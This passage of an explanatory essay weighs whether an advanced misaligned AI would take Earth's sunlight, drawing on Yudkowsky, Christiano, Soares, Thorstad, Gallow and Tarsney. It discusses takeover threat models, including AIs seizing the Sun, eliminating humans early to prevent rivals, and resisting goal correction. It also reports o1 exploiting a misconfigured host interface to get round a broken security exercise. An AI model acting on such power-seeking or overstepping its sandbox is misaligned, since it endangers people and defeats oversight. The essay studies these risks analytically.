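The share of sunlight given up to spare the Earth also depends on where the collectors are. If they sit beyond the Earth's orbit, they lose only the light the Earth blocks, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or $77 on Arnault's scale. A swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres wide for the whole face of the Sun to be visible from the Earth. About 14 millionths of the sunlight would escape through the gap, equivalent to $2.3 million, and most of it would miss the Earth. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that misses. The share is still small, but $77 is the lowest figure rather than a typical one.

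Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could pay for the light. The principle, known since David Ricardo, is that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive one five hours in 50. But the principle only compares trading with not trading. It assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land, and leaves out the option of taking the land. After cars arrived, horses could still do useful work, but it was often worth less than their hay.

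The sunlight reaching the Earth comes to about 22 million watts per person for eight billion people, while a human body runs on about 100. To keep this sunlight through trade alone, people would have to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce itself with the same energy.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers bees as a hopeful precedent. Humans could probably wipe them out, but we protect them out of self-interest because they pollinate plants. This shows that a weak species can be worth keeping, but the example holds only as long as we have no cheaper way to pollinate. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes the same point about cows, which we keep partly because we can't yet make anything more useful out of the same atoms.

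A better reply is that people would fight back if an AI took their sunlight. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks it unlikely that they would die passively as industry expanded around them. If the AI lost more than one part in 2.2 billion of its resources to this resistance, it would do better to leave them the sunlight.

The prospect of losses in a war gives an AI some reason to keep peace with humanity, but not a reliable one. The stronger the AI is, the less it would lose. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humanity extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares adds that people left to themselves might build a rival superintelligence, which is a reason to deal with them early. A weak AI would have more to lose and so more reason to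 bargain, but Christiano also thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for it to win.

### Before the sphere exists

The sunlight that reaches the Earth is a tiny share of what a finished sphere would collect, but it is nearly all that an industry still confined to the Earth can use. The same goes for land, water and ore. A swarm that collected a millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,200 times as much energy as the Earth receives, and leaving us our light would reduce its supply by 0.045 per cent. This percentage halves every time the industry doubles in size, so it is highest at the start, when the AI has the least to spare.

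Waste heat from industry could also make the Earth uninhabitable, even if nothing blocked its sunlight. Suppose the industry ran on fusion, or on power beamed down from space, and gave off heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That is about 600 times humanity's present energy use, and it would warm the planet by at least six degrees. If energy use doubled every month, it would reach that level in about nine months. Christiano considers such damage, as a by-product of rapid industrial growth, more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere.

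Avoiding the damage would mainly delay the AI. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates a delay of probably less than a month, and a loss of well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. These are guesses about an industry that nobody has designed, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor before the loss mattered much to a patient AI with no rivals.

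Redwood Research names impatience and competition as two conditions under which an AI could lose much more by protecting the Earth. If several AIs were racing to expand and each doubled its industry every month, one that paused for a month to protect the Earth would end up half the size of its rivals.

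## Whether an advanced AI would want all of a star's energy

An AI would give up very little energy by sparing the Earth, but whether it would do so only matters if it expands far enough to need our sunlight. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that his comparison with Arnault's $77 assumes some superintelligence will take all the sunlight, when it might stop at a few gigawatts. He gives four reasons for the assumption.

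### Yudkowsky's four reasons

Yudkowsky argues that developers would discard an unambitious AI. He imagines one that escapes from OpenAI into the woods, runs on a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call it a failure and build another, and if OpenAI stopped, its competitors would carry on. This explains why companies won't settle for idle AIs, but a company would also count an AI that seized the Sun as a failure. Commercial pressure favours AIs that do a lot of work for customers, but that doesn't mean it favours AIs that want unlimited energy for themselves. The argument is stronger when it rests on the number of AIs. Yudkowsky notes that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, don't. Similarly, among many superintelligences, one ambitious AI might be enough to capture the Sun's energy, provided that the others don't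 stop it.

Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. Yudkowsky's example is a 2024 test in which OpenAI gave an early version of its model o1 a computer-security exercise. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, and used it to start a fresh copy of the program with a command to print the hidden text. Yudkowsky attributes this to o1's training, in which OpenAI rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. This taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another route. He expects any AI that can cure cancer or ageing to need more of this persistence.

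He is probably right about persistence, but a persistent agent needn't want unlimited resources. o1 went to unexpected lengths to get the one flag its task required. Curing ageing might take a great deal of energy, possibly more than anyone intended to provide, but the task has an end, and persistence doesn't explain why an AI would keep gathering energy afterwards.

An agent can also be persistent and still care about side effects. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gave GPT-4o the same task and asked whether it would infect people to speed up the research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave moral reasons. An AI can therefore understand more than the literal wording of its instructions. However, a chatbot's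 answer to a leading question is poor evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a long task.

Yudkowsky's next reason is about satisficers, agents that stop once a result is good enough. A satisficer will accept any plan that clears its threshold, including building a maximizer to do the work, which might even be the easiest plan for a lazy agent. This shows that a satisficer could build a maximizer, but not that it would. It could also clear the threshold by doing the job modestly and then switching itself off. A satisficer that wanted to keep its result safe would also have a reason not to create something more powerful than itself.

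An AI with modest goals might not try to keep them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality, which means choosing effective means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI has less reason to resist people's attempts to correct its goals, but also less reason to protect modest ones.

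The last reason is that a single unlimited goal among many could be enough. Yudkowsky thinks training may leave an AI with a messy collection of perhaps a hundred goals. He also thinks a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one limited in space, time and effort, because the limits have to be added. At least one of the hundred would then probably be a goal for which the AI "can always do a little better by expending one more erg of energy", and he thinks one is enough to make the AI want to enclose the Sun. If each of a hundred independent goals had a 1 per cent chance of being unlimited, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But the improvement from more energy might be tiny, and the AI's other goals might weigh against what it would have to do to get it.

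### What the rest of the Sun is worth

Suppose that an AI values energy according to

utility = E / (E + 10¹⁷)

where E is its power supply in watts. More energy always raises this AI's utility, so it meets Yudkowsky's condition, but the utility never quite reaches 1. At 10¹⁷ watts, roughly the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, the AI has half of all it can get. At 10²⁰ watts, about a four-millionth of the Sun's output, it has 99.9 per cent.

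If the AI at 10²⁰ watts tries to seize the rest of the Sun's output, there is a probability p that the attempt destroys it. Success has a utility of almost exactly 1 and destruction has a utility of 0, so the expected utility of trying is about 1 − p. Staying put has a utility of 0.999, so the AI should not try if the risk of destruction is above about 0.1 per cent. An AI whose utility is E would multiply its utility by 3.8 million if it succeeded, so it should try even if its chance of success were one in three million.

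A limit on utility isn't reassuring by itself. If we replace 10¹⁷ with 10³⁰ in the formula, utility still can't exceed 1, but it rises in almost a straight line up to the Sun's full output, so that AI would gamble much like the one with no limit. A limit is reassuring only if the AI gets most of what it wants from an amount of energy that leaves plenty for everyone else.

If enclosing the Sun had no drawbacks or risks, all of these AIs would do it, since even the easily satisfied one would gain a tenth of a per cent. Extra resources may also make an AI safer. Suppose the AI at 10²⁰ watts has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed by a rival, and a larger industry would halve this. Halving the risk would add about 0.005 to its expected utility, five times as much as the extra energy would add directly. An AI with modest goals could therefore expand a long way out of caution. But expansion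 can also make enemies, and a few good defences might protect it as well without a whole star's energy.

### Is energy useful whatever the goal?

Many arguments for an energy-hungry AI rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as energy and matter. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, the usefulness of energy explains why an AI might want solar panels, but whether it would enclose the Sun also depends on what it would be willing to sacrifice.

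Some researchers have tried to prove that AIs would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that agents tend to do better by keeping their options open. For example, an agent might choose between shutting down for good and entering a room that leads to several further states, where each state, including shutdown, has a reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the best reward will more often be in one of the states reached through the room than in the single shutdown state, so most shuffles favour entering the room.

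Thorstad objects that counting the ways an agent's values could be shuffled among outcomes is little guide to the agents that developers will actually build. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that would make him a criminal, without making him any more likely to become one. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. The same counting would then imply that most agents enter the network and stay there, and if that seems absurd, it is a reason to doubt the original argument too.

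This is a good objection to the theorem, but it depends heavily on training. Thorstad was very unlikely to become a robber because he had a fairly ordinary moral upbringing. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that developers can reliably give an AI the equivalent of that upbringing.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are picked at random from all possible desires. Gallow proves that such an AI is equally likely to prefer either of two options. With more options, or a series of choices, three weak biases appear, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the AI's desires, and acts that allow it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources. An AI that only wanted to deliver milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather them. In another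 of Gallow's examples, the bias towards later choices makes the AI more likely to play Russian roulette, because surviving leads to another choice while the safe option ends the game.

Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false", but the result depends heavily on what it means to choose an AI's desires at random. These desires are about complete ways the world could go, including what the AI does, so the AI is as likely to dislike gathering energy as to like it. Developers train AIs to get results rather than choosing their goals this way, and energy helps with many of the results people want. Gallow grants that training an AI for a task could make it more likely to want to do that task, and ends by asking for empirical work on what future AIs will want.

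Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis that they will. Agents whose goals we don't know tend to favor options that give them more power, but we often can't say which of two options gives more. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster will take the first option, and an agent that is happy with only one outcome will take the second, so no ranking of the options by power would predict both choices.

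Tarsney expects the thesis to be more predictive when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. That chance would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or pursuing it had very serious drawbacks. An AI that could take over the solar system unopposed might have such a chance, but one surrounded by equally capable rivals would not. The easily satisfied AI with 10²⁰ watts already has excellent prospects, so it might not be tempted.

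### Projecting greed and projecting contentment

A related complaint is that the unbounded maximizer, an agent for which no amount is ever enough, is a greedy person or a growth-obsessed company reimagined as a machine. Gallow makes a more precise version of this point. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who argues that a superintelligence would gather resources because the costs would be low is already assuming something about its desires.

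Yudkowsky replies with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that competes for every pawn without any human-like passion. It searches for moves that lead to a win, and pawns help it win. Someone could build a version that gave away a pawn or two once its win was secure, but that version wouldn't be any simpler. The example is a good answer to the idea that only a greedy mind would compete so hard, but it doesn't show how much an AI would want. Stockfish competes for everything on the board and does nothing to acquire a second board, or more computers to make its win more certain.

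Expecting an AI to be content with less than a star's energy also projects human traits onto it. People often stop pursuing more because they are tired or bored, and an AI may have no equivalent of these states. Yudkowsky adds that someone who seems unambitious has never had the chance to run the universe, so we can't be sure they would turn it down.

### An AI that cares slightly

An AI could want nearly all of the Sun's energy and still leave the Earth its share. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that this would take so little of the AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more on protecting the environment, on sparing people they mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano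 expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, with many possible ways of caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine putting the chance of this at 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". In response to Soares's worry that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence, he argued that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. Neither Shulman nor Christiano finds the overall picture comforting. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at roughly 50 per cent, most likely because AIs at war with each other would need to grab resources quickly.

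Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also doubts that slight care would preserve us as we are. People who set out to preserve nature might, with enough power, remove the suffering of wild animals, and an AI might similarly keep a copy of humanity altered to suit its tastes. Other critics add that an AI with a trillionth part of kindness could also have a trillionth part of cruelty. Christiano and Shulman make a good case that complete indifference is far from certain, but they have much less evidence about whether the AI would care about us in a way we would like.

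### Evidence from the sky

If AIs usually wanted all of a star's energy, we might expect to see the results around other stars. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has used this argument against the idea that runaway AI explains why we see no other civilisations. He argues that the AIs would have survived their creators and should have left Dyson spheres or other huge structures that we could see. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) makes a similar point, that even if most aliens lived like monks, an accident with a badly designed superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

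Astronomers have searched for such structures by looking for their waste heat. According to Wright's 2020 review, one search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars found no good candidates, and another, using infrared data from across the sky, found four, all probably distant red giants. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) laid the groundwork for a survey of about 100,000 galaxies, which found none filled with Dyson spheres. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) used microwave maps to look for galaxies wrapped in cold artificial dust. Lacki found none in a region containing three million galaxies and concluded that societies on that scale are so rare that they basically don't exist.

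What this says about motive depends on how many civilisations there are. Suppose that we would expect n advanced AIs within range of a search, and that a fraction f of them build something the search would detect. The chance of finding nothing is then roughly

chance of finding nothing = e^(−fn)

If n is 1,000, finding no enclosed stars would be surprising unless f is below about 0.3 per cent. If n is 0.01, finding none is 99 per cent likely even if every AI encloses its star. Nobody knows which value of n is closer to the truth. *Infrared and Optical Detectability of Dyson Spheres at White Dwarf Stars* (2022) quotes estimates of between 50,000 and a billion technological civilisations in our galaxy, while Michael Hart argued in 1975 that ours is the only one.

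*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that nobody may build Dyson spheres because nobody needs so much power. That explanation risks what Wright and colleagues call the "monocultural fallacy", explaining why we see no aliens by a typical alien motive when the motive would have to hold for every species. If civilisations are common, a general lack of interest doesn't explain why we see no Dyson spheres, because a few exceptions could be visible across enormous distances. Rarity is therefore the simpler explanation, and if civilisations are rare, we can infer almost nothing from the lack of Dyson spheres about what AIs want.

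Our own galaxy is an especially poor test of whether AIs usually expand. Wright and colleagues point out that we might only be able to exist in a galaxy that nobody had already taken over. We would then find the Milky Way empty even if AIs usually expanded, so other galaxies provide better evidence.

Dyson's original argument hardly depended on motive. Voros (2014), in *Galactic-scale macro-engineering*, describes the rules Dyson set himself in 1966: think of the biggest artificial activities that physics allows, use only technology that people can already understand, and ignore the cost. He was looking for the most conspicuous civilisation in perhaps a million, rather than an average one, because it would be the easiest to find. He also declined "to presume any spirit of benevolence" among aliens, in a passage quoted in *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*. One builder in a million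 societies would have been enough to justify his search. Anyone forecasting what AI will do in our solar system, however, has to show that a typical superintelligence would enclose the Sun, or that an unusual one would get the chance and nobody would stop it.
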